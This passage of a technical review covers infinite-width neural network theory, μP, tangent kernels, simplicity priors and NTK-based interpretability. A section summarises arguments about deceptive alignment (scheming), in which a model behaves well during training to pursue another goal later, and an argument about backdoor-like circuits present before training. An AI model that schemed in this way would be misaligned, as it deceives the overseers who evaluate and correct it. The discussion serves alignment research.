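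Weight decay repairs this. At each step, the usual optimizer multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth caused by the updates, and the relative size of an update becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Raising $\lambda$ by the same factor that μP lowers $\eta$ keeps the product constant, so wide and narrow networks learn at the same relative speed. Several groups had already found that transfer works well only when $\lambda$ is scaled this way. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts like a warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start, and that a stronger explicit warm-up can largely replace it.

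In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated which part of μP matters most for GPT-style models trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay). They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard parametrization. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. Raising only this rate made hyperparameters transfer about as well under the standard parametrization as under μP. Lowering it in μP brought back the instabilities of standard training.

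The two findings are compatible. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard parametrization already lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers in proportion to $1/m$, and they scale weight decay to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant. The importance of the embedding layer also fits the original reasoning, because a lookup does not sum over the neurons of a wide layer, so its learning rate need not fall with width. But the theory assumes a fixed dataset and a number of steps that is small compared with the width. Neither assumption holds in these training runs, because developers train for many steps and use more data for larger models.

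Whether a wide network learns features also depends on the loss. Infinite-width theory predicts that networks in the standard parametrization either become unstable or stop learning features as they widen, yet they work well in practice. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) traces this to cross-entropy loss, which lets the raw outputs grow without bound while the loss, the gradients and the hidden responses stay stable. The learning rate can therefore be large enough for all hidden layers to keep learning features. Yang and Hu's classification excludes these networks because it counts growing outputs as unstable. Squared loss does not have this effect.

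Learning-rate transfer does not always have to be precise. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that with Muon, a newer optimizer, the best learning rate shifted noticeably with width, but the loss depended so little on the rate that one copied from a narrower network was only slightly worse. In other cases, the transfer rule has to be derived again, as Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *GQA-μP* for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention whose weight matrices the standard derivation does not cover.

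### Following the kernels as they change

Physicists looked for equations that describe the feature-learning limit. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) adapted dynamical mean-field theory, a method for systems with many randomly interacting parts, to this problem.

Their equations describe each hidden layer with two kernels. The first is the average, over neurons, of the product of each neuron's responses to two inputs at two times in training. The second is the same average for the backpropagated error signals. These kernels determine the tangent kernel at every moment, and therefore the outputs.

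To find them, the theory follows a typical neuron. With one hidden layer, the neuron's weighted sum for input $x$ at time $t$ is

$$h(x,t)=u(x)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(s)\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{d}\,g(x_i,s)\,ds.$$

Here $u(x)$ is the neuron's random Gaussian starting value, $e_i(s)$ is the remaining error on training example $i$ at time $s$, and $g(x_i,s)$ is the neuron's error signal for that example. The number $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. At $\gamma_0=0$, the neuron keeps its starting value and the tangent kernel stays fixed. Setting $\gamma_0=1$ gives the same limit that Yang and Hu derived for μP. In deeper networks, the equation also includes the kernels of neighbouring layers and terms for the reuse of weights.

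The equations are circular, since the kernels determine how the neurons behave and averages over the neurons determine the kernels. To solve them, a computer starts with a guess for the kernels, simulates many typical neurons, averages over the neurons to get better kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing.

In one simple case, the solution shows what feature learning does. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer whose training inputs are all at right angles to each other and equally long. Write $y$ for the size of the vector of labels and $\Delta$ for the size of the remaining error. Then

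$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,(y-\Delta)^2}\;\Delta.$$

With $\gamma_0=0$, the error shrinks at the constant rate 2, as the tangent kernel predicts. With $\gamma_0=10$ and $y=1$, the rate starts at 2 and rises to about 20. The hidden layer's kernel grows from 1 to about 10 in the direction of the labels and stays at 1 in every other direction. Training has therefore made the network more sensitive to the distinction it was trained to make, which cannot happen when the kernel is fixed.

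To test the theory on a nonlinear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained one with three hidden layers on 10 images from CIFAR-10. At widths of about 500 neurons or more, its kernels matched the theory almost perfectly. They also found that when ReLU networks and some others are trained with weight decay, the final function is again kernel regression, but with the tangent kernel from the end of training, which depends on the whole training run.

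Computing that kernel is expensive. For $n$ examples and $T$ training steps, the costs grow as follows:

| | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tangent kernel | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
| Dynamical mean-field theory | $n^2T^2$ | $n^3T^3$ |
| Training a network of width $m$ | $m^2$ | $nm^2T$ |

With $n = 1,000$ examples and $T = 1,000$ steps, solving the theory's equations takes about $10^{18}$ operations, while training a network of width 1,000 takes about $10^{12}$. Solving the equations is faster than training only if each layer has many more than $nT$ neurons, which is one million here. The theory still takes far less computation than the exact calculation, which grows exponentially, but it reverses the advantage that made the tangent kernel attractive. Bordelon and Pehlevan also acknowledge that their derivation uses heuristic methods from physics and is not fully rigorous.

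### Infinite depth

All these limits keep the number of layers fixed. To let depth grow as well, theorists study residual networks, in which each block adds its result to a running total. With $L$ blocks, they multiply each result by $L^{-\alpha}$ so that the total does not explode.

Choosing $\alpha$ raises the same problem as scaling with width did. At initialization, the random contributions of $L$ blocks add up to about $\sqrt L$, so $\alpha=\tfrac12$ keeps their total stable. But training changes the blocks in a coordinated way, and these changes add up to about $L$. To keep the total stable with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, each block can change its own output by only about $1/\sqrt L$, so a block with several layers becomes lazy as the network gets deeper. With $\alpha=1$, each block can change its output by an amount of order 1.

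Experiments favour $\alpha=1$ for language models. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), the best learning rate shifted with depth under the standard parametrization, μP without depth scaling, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compared $\alpha=0$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with the Scion optimizer, tuning the learning rate at each depth. Only $\alpha=1$ gave a consistently lower loss as the models got deeper.

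The rigorous theory covers a simpler case. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) studies residual networks with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and a single weight matrix per block. Such a block is linear in its weights, so it has no internal layers to become lazy. The main obstacle was again that the backward pass reuses each weight matrix. During training, the resulting correlation persists even at infinite width, but it shrinks with depth. Each block contributes a correlation of order $1/L^2$, compared with $1/L$ for the main effect of training. With 100 blocks, the main effects add up to order 1 and the correlations to about 0.01.

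Yao and colleagues could therefore prove that, under some technical conditions, training converges to a simpler process in which the forward and backward passes use independent random weights. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the difference from the limit shrank with both depth and width, even after 30 epochs. They begin by asking why feature-learning theory still lacks guarantees comparable to those for fixed kernels. Their theorem does not provide such guarantees, because it identifies the limiting process without showing that this process reaches a low loss or generalizes.

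### Corrections for finite width

Another way to include feature learning in the theory is to keep the tangent-kernel scaling but use a finite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) treats a real network as the infinite-width solution plus corrections in powers of $1/m$. The companion essay *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) explains that interactions between neurons vanish at infinite width. These interactions reappear in the first correction, along with feature learning.

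The size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width, because each layer adds an effect of order $1/m$ and the effects accumulate over $L$ layers. A network with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons has a ratio of $3/8{,}192\approx0.0004$, so it behaves almost exactly like its kernel. A network with 100 layers of 500 neurons has a ratio of 0.2, so its features change substantially. The terms the theory leaves out are then of order $0.2^2$, or about 4%. If the ratio is much larger, the approximation fails. Roberts and colleagues argue that networks with a small but non-zero ratio are the right minimal model of deep learning, and that residual connections let deeper networks stay within this range.

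The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, so its depth-to-width ratio is only about 0.008 if each block counts as one layer. By this measure, it should hardly learn features, yet it is one of the models best known for learned representations.

One objection is that the correction is small only because of the parametrization. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations, if a network's output is divided by an extra factor $\gamma$ and the learning rate is adjusted to match, the relative change in the tangent kernel is about $\gamma^2L/m$ to leading order. With the tangent-kernel scaling, $\gamma=1$, the change is $L/m$ and disappears in wide networks. The mean-field scaling sets $\gamma=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, so the change is $\gamma_0^2L$ at any width. On this view, Roberts and colleagues chose a scaling that removes feature learning and then recovered a little of it as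 a correction, although another scaling would have kept it from the start.

Leading-order corrections also fail when feature learning is strong. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested a similar expansion, in powers of $\gamma_0$, on a linear network with five hidden layers and $\gamma_0=1$. The full equations matched the actual training loss, but the expansion did not. The finite-width approach has the advantage of giving explicit formulas for networks close to their kernels.

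### A rule for settings

μP is the main practical result of the work on feature-learning limits, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls it a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory. Engineers can use it to set learning rates and initial weights for a network that would take too much compute to tune directly.

The scaling rule ensures that the hidden neurons in every layer change by a reasonable amount, but it does not set what they come to respond to, so engineers cannot use it to predict how the trained network will behave. Its exponents do not depend on the training data, so an engineer would use the same table to train a model on honest answers or on deceptive ones, and the settings would transfer equally well. Experimenters also judge transfer mainly by the loss, which does not determine how the network behaves in new situations.

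Developers can find a learning rate on a model with 40 million parameters and use it for one with 6.7 billion, but they still have to train the large model to find out how it behaves. Transfer is worthwhile only because the two networks learn different functions while sharing their best settings.

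## Did the theory tell alignment researchers what networks prefer to learn?

Experimenters trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. Going for the coin and going for the end earned the same reward, so the training data fit both goals equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

The outcome depended on the inductive bias of the training process. Larsen and Gillen (2022) opened *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* with this example and asked whether the tangent kernel could describe that bias exactly. They wrote the post in a training programme for alignment researchers, with John Wentworth as their mentor. A natural guess is that a network learns the simplest rule that fits, but this requires a definition of "simple" that suits networks. Program length doesn't work, because the parity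 function, which returns 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones, takes one line of code but is hard for networks to learn.

### The kernel as a prior over labels

A kernel defines a Gaussian prior, meaning a probability distribution over label patterns before anyone has seen a label. For inputs with kernel matrix $K$, the log probability density of a pattern $y$ is

$$\log p(y)=\text{constant}-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}K^{-1}y=\text{constant}-\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

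where the $v_i$ are the eigenmodes, scaled to length 1, and the $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues. A pattern that lies along a mode with a large eigenvalue loses little probability, and one along a mode with a small eigenvalue loses a lot. The probable patterns are therefore also the ones that gradient descent fits fastest. To predict how a network will generalize, one adds the new inputs to the kernel matrix, keeps the training labels fixed, and looks for the new labels that make the whole pattern most probable.

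In a simplified version of the coin problem, a network sees a picture of a level and outputs 1 to run right or −1 to run left. Picture A, labeled 1, has both the coin and the end of the level on the right. Picture B, labeled −1, has both on the left. Picture C is unlabeled and has the end on the right and the coin on the left. We assume the three pictures have the same kernel values as A, B and C in the earlier worked example, where C was three times as similar to A as to B.

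The most probable label for C is then exactly 1, and the pattern with 1 is about 11 times as probable as the pattern with −1. The network runs to the end because C resembles A more than B. For a fully connected network, this resemblance depends only on the pixel values, so a wall that fills much of the picture affects it more than a small coin does.

The most probable labels under this prior match the average output of infinitely wide trained networks, but the spread is different, because training all the weights does not correspond to Bayesian inference. In this example, Bayesian updating gives an 86% chance of a positive output on C. For infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks with this kernel, about 97% of random initializations lead to a positive output.

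### Larsen and Gillen's sine waves

Larsen and Gillen computed the eigenmodes of a small network whose inputs were numbers spread evenly between −π and π. All but the first few were sine waves. Training such a network amounts to fitting the data with a sum of these waves, favoring those with larger eigenvalues.

They now had a mathematically precise simplicity prior, but when they asked what they could learn from it about alignment, their answer was "Unfortunately, not too much." They saw no way to express abstract questions, such as whether a network is deceptive, in terms of sine waves. They hoped that later work might prove, for instance, that a certain network is very unlikely to learn to search through a tree of possible plans. They also suggested using the kernel to check whether a network would treat a lion in the snow as more like a husky in the snow or a lion in grass. Anyone can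 compute that comparison, but in the infinite-width limit the kernel is fixed at initialization, so the result describes the network before it has seen any lions.

In the comments, one reader suspected that the sine waves came from the toy problem's symmetry. If shifting all the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, the kernel matrix and the shift share eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors of a shift are sine waves. Photographs might have quite different modes, but the difficulty would remain, because any set of modes describes only which outputs go with which inputs. If an honest model and a deceptive one give the same answers on some set of inputs, those answers have the same decomposition.

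The prior's predictions also failed to match a network in a test run after publication. One of the authors trained a three-layer ReLU network on five data points and noticed two bumps in the learned curve, on either side of zero. The author had expected something closer to straight lines between the points. To check whether the prior predicted the bumps, the author compared the probabilities it gave to several possible values at each place. At one bump, the highest of these values was the most probable, which seemed to fit. But the probability kept rising for values up to about 3, and the network had no such spike. At the other bump, the most probable value lay in the wrong direction. The author wrote of being "deeply confused" and suspected a mistake in the theory or the code, but nobody in the discussion resolved the discrepancy.

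Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable value at a single new point is the prediction of kernel regression. So either the trained network was far from that prediction even on five data points, or the code was wrong and the test gives no evidence about the prior.

### Training as random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues at Oxford used infinite width in another way. If you draw a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly, some functions will turn up more often than others because more settings of the weights produce them. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), they asked whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions with roughly the same frequencies. If it does, the inductive bias comes mainly from the architecture and the initial distribution of the weights, and the details of training matter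 much less.

For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the probability under random sampling is

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they produce any function that fits $S$. Actually drawing weights until they fit thousands of images would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated these probabilities with the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), which describes random networks exactly at infinite width.

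In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images and stopped training each network as soon as it fitted them all. They also drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. Two networks counted as having learned the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labeled in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways.

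The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability among both the trained networks and the Gaussian-process samples. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

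The correlation also appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on photographs of clothing. Adding a pooling layer to the convolutional network made the function with the fewest errors more probable under both training and random sampling. A network that classified film reviews also showed a reasonable correlation, though with only 50 test reviews and 10,000 training runs.

The training method had some effect. When Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. They regard such differences as second-order, since even 2.67% is far below the 50% error of a typical function that fits the training data.

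The Gaussian process of untrained networks predicted the results of gradient descent better than the tangent kernel did, even though the tangent kernel is supposed to describe gradient descent. Ten million samples from the tangent kernel included the functions found by only 65.8% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the kernel's infinitely small learning rate might be responsible.

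Training and random sampling agreed less after the experimenters randomized 20% of the training labels. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and functions found by both methods now made up only 24.3% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the relative sizes of basins in the loss. If one function occupies a vastly larger volume of parameter space than the others, training is likely to reach it whatever path it takes. When the volumes are more similar, other influences can determine which function training finds.

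That makes the result hard to apply to the coin. All the test images came from the same source as the training images, where one answer was usually much more probable than the other. The experiments don't show how much two rules differ in volume when they agree on every familiar input but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### Are simple functions probable?

Mingard and colleagues also found that simpler functions tended to be more probable and to make fewer errors. They measured a function's complexity by the share of test images that have a close neighbour with the opposite label. *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* (2021) presented this work to alignment researchers as a possible explanation of why networks generalize, and Mingard joined the discussion that followed.

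The commenter interstice, who had started the earlier debate about feature learning, objected that "probable functions are simple" and "simple functions are probable" are different claims. The theoretical argument, which rests on a result called the Levin bound, supports only the first. If random weights produce a function with probability $p$, about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits are enough to specify it, given the rule that turns weights into functions. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs only about 10 bits. Probable functions therefore have short descriptions, but a simple function may still be improbable.

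Another commenter worked out a case small enough to check by hand. A single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has two weights and a bias. It outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive. If all three numbers are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the chances of some familiar functions are:

| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13/48 |
| 1 if either input is 1 (OR) | 2/48 |
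| 1 if both inputs are 1 (AND) | 1/48 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 0 |

The constant function is the simplest and by far the most probable. XOR, the parity function for two inputs, is about as easy to describe as OR, but a network without a hidden layer cannot represent it. Adding a hidden layer makes XOR possible, but other simple functions are improbable or impossible for larger networks. Mingard agreed with the objection, said that the group had never claimed that all simple functions are probable, and gave the identity function as an example of one with a small volume.

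Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal behind many discussions of simplicity, requires both claims. It gives every computable hypothesis a probability that depends on the length of its program, so no short program is very improbable. This guarantees that it will eventually match any computable predictor. In the discussion of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, interstice noted that a learner restricted to linear functions could also satisfy the claim that probable functions are simple. Another participant suggested the name "pseudosimplicity prior" for a prior that gives some important simple functions very little probability, and interstice accepted the description. An argument that a network will learn some goal because the goal is easy to describe needs the stronger claim that simple functions are probable.

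### Does the right prior need features?

In a comment on Larsen and Gillen's post, interstice praised the survey but pointed out that the tangent kernel cannot explain feature learning. Another commenter asked why a theory of generalization should have to explain it. Bayesian learning multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it fits the data, and none of its steps involves learning features. A prior that generalized exactly as networks do would still be a useful theory. On this view, networks may do better than their kernels simply because their implicit prior is slightly better.

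interstice replied that researchers can look inside a network and see neurons that have come to detect curves or dogs' noses, and that these neurons probably help it classify. Features also have to be useful for pretraining to work, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were useless for a single task. Any prior that matched real networks would therefore probably explain feature learning, at least implicitly.

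The earlier example of the cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$ suggests how both could be right. A Gaussian prior that treats all directions alike needs far more examples to learn the cubic than a suitable network does, and slightly adjusting the prior would not close the gap. But a different prior could be built by drawing a random direction and then a random curve along it. Bayesian updating would concentrate probability on the right direction as data came in. This would amount to feature learning, although the theory would describe it only in terms of probabilities. Such a prior would be enough to predict outputs, but inspecting a network for a hidden goal would still require knowing how its neurons represent the direction.

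Mingard went further in the 2021 discussion, claiming that features let a smaller network represent the right function but do not improve its inductive bias. In the argument, one freezes all the layers except the last at random values, samples the output weights, discards every network that does not fit the data, and repeats this with new random layers. In expectation, this gives the same distribution over functions as sampling all the weights. So if SGD also samples functions in proportion to their volume, learning features should not change how the network generalizes.

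interstice accepted this for random sampling but not for SGD. If a narrow network with random hidden layers can't fit the data, one could widen it, keep redrawing all its weights, or train it with SGD, and interstice saw no reason why these should lead to the same generalization. The argument also has a weakness for narrow networks. Discarding the failures selects hidden layers that suit the data, so the surviving features are no longer typical random ones.

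Even this selection disappears at infinite width. A paper that interstice later found shows that, after conditioning on the training data, the weights in every layer but the last keep their original distribution. The cubic example also counts against Mingard's claim, because the NNGP kernel of a fully connected network also treats all directions alike. Mingard called the view a conjecture and wanted a rigorous comparison between trained and randomly sampled networks of the same finite width before accepting it.

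### Arguments about deceptive models

Some alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well during training only to look aligned, so that it can pursue another goal later. They call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that it is the default outcome of machine learning. The deceptive model and the aligned one behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

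Hubinger considered two possibilities. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn early on. As evidence, Hubinger cited copies of the language model BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. With low path dependence, all runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. For this, Hubinger cited grokking (the delayed generalization described earlier) and the work of Mingard and colleagues. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possibilities plausible.

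Infinite-width theory therefore contributed little to the argument, and only indirectly. Hubinger took the claim that the path of training matters little from Mingard and colleagues, whose evidence for it relied on Gaussian-process estimates. The reasons for expecting deception come from elsewhere. For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compared how complex each kind of model would be to specify in the weights and how much computation it would need to run. A deceptive model doesn't have to store what its developers want, because it can infer this from what it has learned about the world, but doing so takes extra computation.

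Infinite-width results cannot support this comparison. At infinite width, random sampling leaves the hidden layers random, so they contain no stored goal whose complexity could be measured. Mingard and colleagues also identified functions by their labels on familiar test images. A deceptive model and an aligned one would give the same labels on those images, so they would count as a single function.

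Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, suggested that deceptive circuits might exist in a network before training begins. Suppose an attacker could train a network to behave normally on the usual data and badly on a few special inputs. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that training mostly selects useful subnetworks already present at the start. On some versions of it, the parts needed for the bad behaviour must also be present at the start. Ordinary training would not select against them, since they perform well on the usual data. Demski's argument uses no infinite-width result, though it resembles the lazy limit, where the features are fixed from the beginning. Demski first saw the argument as an objection to that version of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure.

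Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming cited Mingard's work as a possible reason to think that SGD favours simplicity even before reward is taken into account. Carlsmith had not investigated the claim in depth and made his point on the condition that the claim was right. The report's better-known counting argument does not depend on infinite-width theory. The argument is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that does not scheme must have benign motives, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer.

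In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked this reasoning by pointing out that a similar count would predict that networks never generalize, since nearly all the functions that fit a training set do badly on new data. In the digit experiment, for example, only about one in $10^{25}$ ways of labelling the 100 test images has three errors or fewer, yet the trained networks made about two errors on average.

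Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound but replied that the arguments for deception had always been about parameters, so a function that many settings of the weights produce should count for more than one that few produce. Carlsmith replied that his report also contained two arguments that depend on the path of training, which Belrose and Pope had not addressed.

Mingard and colleagues estimated counts of weight settings for their digit classifiers. Hubinger was happy in principle to count this way, but thought nobody understood parameter space well enough to do it effectively for deception. A researcher who tried would also need a way to tell which sampled networks were deceptive, and the networks' answers on the training data would not reveal it.

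## Which tools in safety research use the tangent kernel?

Researchers can study what a particular model has learned without taking the infinite-width limit. They train the network, then compute its empirical NTK from the gradients at the trained parameters. This kernel contains whatever features training produced, because the gradients pass through the trained hidden layers.

Outside the lazy limit, researchers have to train the network before they can compute its final kernel, and no general theorem connects that kernel to the function the network has learned. In the forum post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), the researcher Jennifer Lin uses the name "empirical NTK hypothesis" for the conjecture that regression with the final kernel still approximates the network. Experiments have confirmed it in some cases, such as the small image classifiers of Vyas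 and colleagues, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

### Looking for features in a trained network

Interpretability researchers have to decide which parts of a network to interpret. At first they often studied single neurons. Now the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which they use to look for meaningful combinations of neurons within a layer. Lin regards both choices as guesses, and argued in 2022 that theory might offer a better choice. The finite-width theory of Roberts and colleagues describes a trained network as a regression on features that have adapted to the data, and these features might be more natural to study than neurons.

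Lin also distinguished two parts of the larger dream of turning a network into readable code. The first is to find the "programming language" that an architecture and a training method lead to, and the second is to read the program that a particular training run produces in that language. Most interpretability work attempts the second, while a theory covering a whole class of architectures might help with the first. One practical obstacle was that the number of features in the theory grows with the number of weights, and networks have far more weights than neurons.

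The eigenvectors of the empirical NTK offer a way to choose among them. Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025, revised May 2026) starts with a set of $N$ inputs to a network with $C$ outputs. It computes the kernel for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs, arranges the values in an $NC \times NC$ matrix, and finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns numbers to the inputs. If these numbers match where some property is present or absent, such as "the next word is a noun", the eigenvector is a candidate for a feature that the network uses. A sudden drop in the eigenvalues, which Lin calls a cliff, suggests how many such features there are.

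Lin first tried this on networks whose features were known. One kind learns to store more features than it has neurons. The eigenvalues of its tangent kernel dropped sharply twice, first at the number of features the network could reconstruct and again at the total number of features. The leading eigenvectors matched the true features after a rescaling that accounted for the features' different weights in the loss.

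Another network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. Such networks are known to solve the task with waves, for example $\cos(2\pi k(a+b)/29)$ for different frequencies $k$. The 14 distinct frequencies each have a sine and a cosine, so a full family of waves has 28 members. The eigenvalues had two cliffs of 56 eigenvalues each, enough for two families per cliff. After a rotation that the symmetry of the data suggests, the eigenvectors of the first cliff matched waves in $a$ and waves in $b$, and those of the second matched waves in $a+b$ and waves in $a-b$.

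The first cliff was present before training. Lin traces it to the way the network receives its inputs, which makes the kernel of the hidden weights zero for any two examples that have no number in common. This cliff is therefore evidence about the data and the architecture. Only the second cliff is evidence of learning, and it appeared around epoch 90, at the same time as grokking (delayed generalization).

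Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking can be a transition from lazy training to feature learning. On their account, a network first fits the training data much as its initial kernel would. This solution generalizes badly if the kernel's large eigenmodes match the task poorly. The features keep changing after the training loss is low, and the network eventually reaches a solution that generalizes. They used dynamical mean-field theory to describe this in a two-layer network learning a polynomial. They found that the output scale, which controls how lazy training is, also controls the delay before generalization. For other cases, including one-layer transformers, their evidence is experimental. Lin's second cliff fits this account because it is a change in the kernel at the time of grokking.

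Lin hopes that such signals could one day show when a model learns a particular feature and which training examples contributed to it. In the addition network, the match with the sum waves grew gradually, and fastest near the start of grokking. But Lin knew in advance which waves to look for, and nobody yet knows what pattern to look for in the case of deception.

The test on a language model used Gemma-3-270M, a small model that Google has released, with 18 layers. Lin took 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple children's stories and labelled each by the grammar of the word that the model predicted next. At every layer, the method found the top 25 eigenvectors, using only the gradients for one weight matrix. For comparison, Lin took the top 25 directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the hidden responses vary most. For each grammatical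 property, half the passages served to choose the best direction and the other half to test it. The score is the chance that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Property of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
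| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties that Lin tested, all except third person. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, though. Lin chose it because 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train a sparse autoencoder, and counts the kernel's ability to work with so little data as an advantage. The comparison may also favour the kernel because the labels describe the predicted word and the kernel is built from gradients of the predictions, whereas PCA uses only the hidden responses.

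These results are observations that no theorem supports. The networks were not in the lazy regime, and Lin describes using the kernel there as speculation that turned out to work. No one has shown that changing a network along one of these eigenvectors changes its behaviour in the expected way, which would be stronger evidence that the network uses the feature.

### Is fine-tuning nearly linear?

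The kernel is better justified in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model already has useful features and may need only a small change to its weights to learn a new task. A linearized model could then describe fine-tuning accurately, with the pretrained model's empirical NTK as the fixed kernel.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. To classify a film review, for instance, the model chooses between "great" and "terrible" as the missing word in a sentence added to the review. With 64 training examples per class, the accuracies on some of the tasks were:

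| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel of the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| The same question, other data (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues then checked whether fine-tuning itself behaved like kernel regression, and found that it consistently did on eight tasks. They counted a task as linear if the linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which still lets an entry change by more than its original size. They set these thresholds by hand and urge readers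 to look at the underlying numbers.

The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gives little information about the task.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. It assumes that pretrained models get better at the task as they get wider, and that an infinitely wide one would solve it perfectly with a suitable prompt before any fine-tuning. The remaining errors are then so small that correcting them barely changes the features. The theorem covers transformers, but its main assumption concerns a limit nobody can observe. It also describes learning a task the model can almost do already, so it may not apply to training that gives a model new goals or abilities.

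Malladi and colleagues used the kernel to explain LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model through a small number of extra parameters. At the start of training, LoRA's gradients are random projections of the full gradients, and random projections to enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products. The kernel consists of inner products between gradients, so LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning is nearly linear, LoRA should learn nearly the same function.

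An engineer can also keep fine-tuning close to linear by adding a penalty. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. They proved that the distance moved by time $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, so it never exceeds that constant divided by $\lambda$. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearized version still grows in proportion to training time, so it becomes weak in long runs. A very strong penalty also harms performance, because the model can't move far enough to learn the task.

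Other measurements suggest that the kernel may change mostly in scale. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), a language model's kernels before and during fine-tuning can have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even as their scale changes. If only the scale changes, all eigenmodes speed up or slow down by the same factor, so training passes through the same functions at a different speed. The paper proves that small deviations from pure scaling add only a controllable error.

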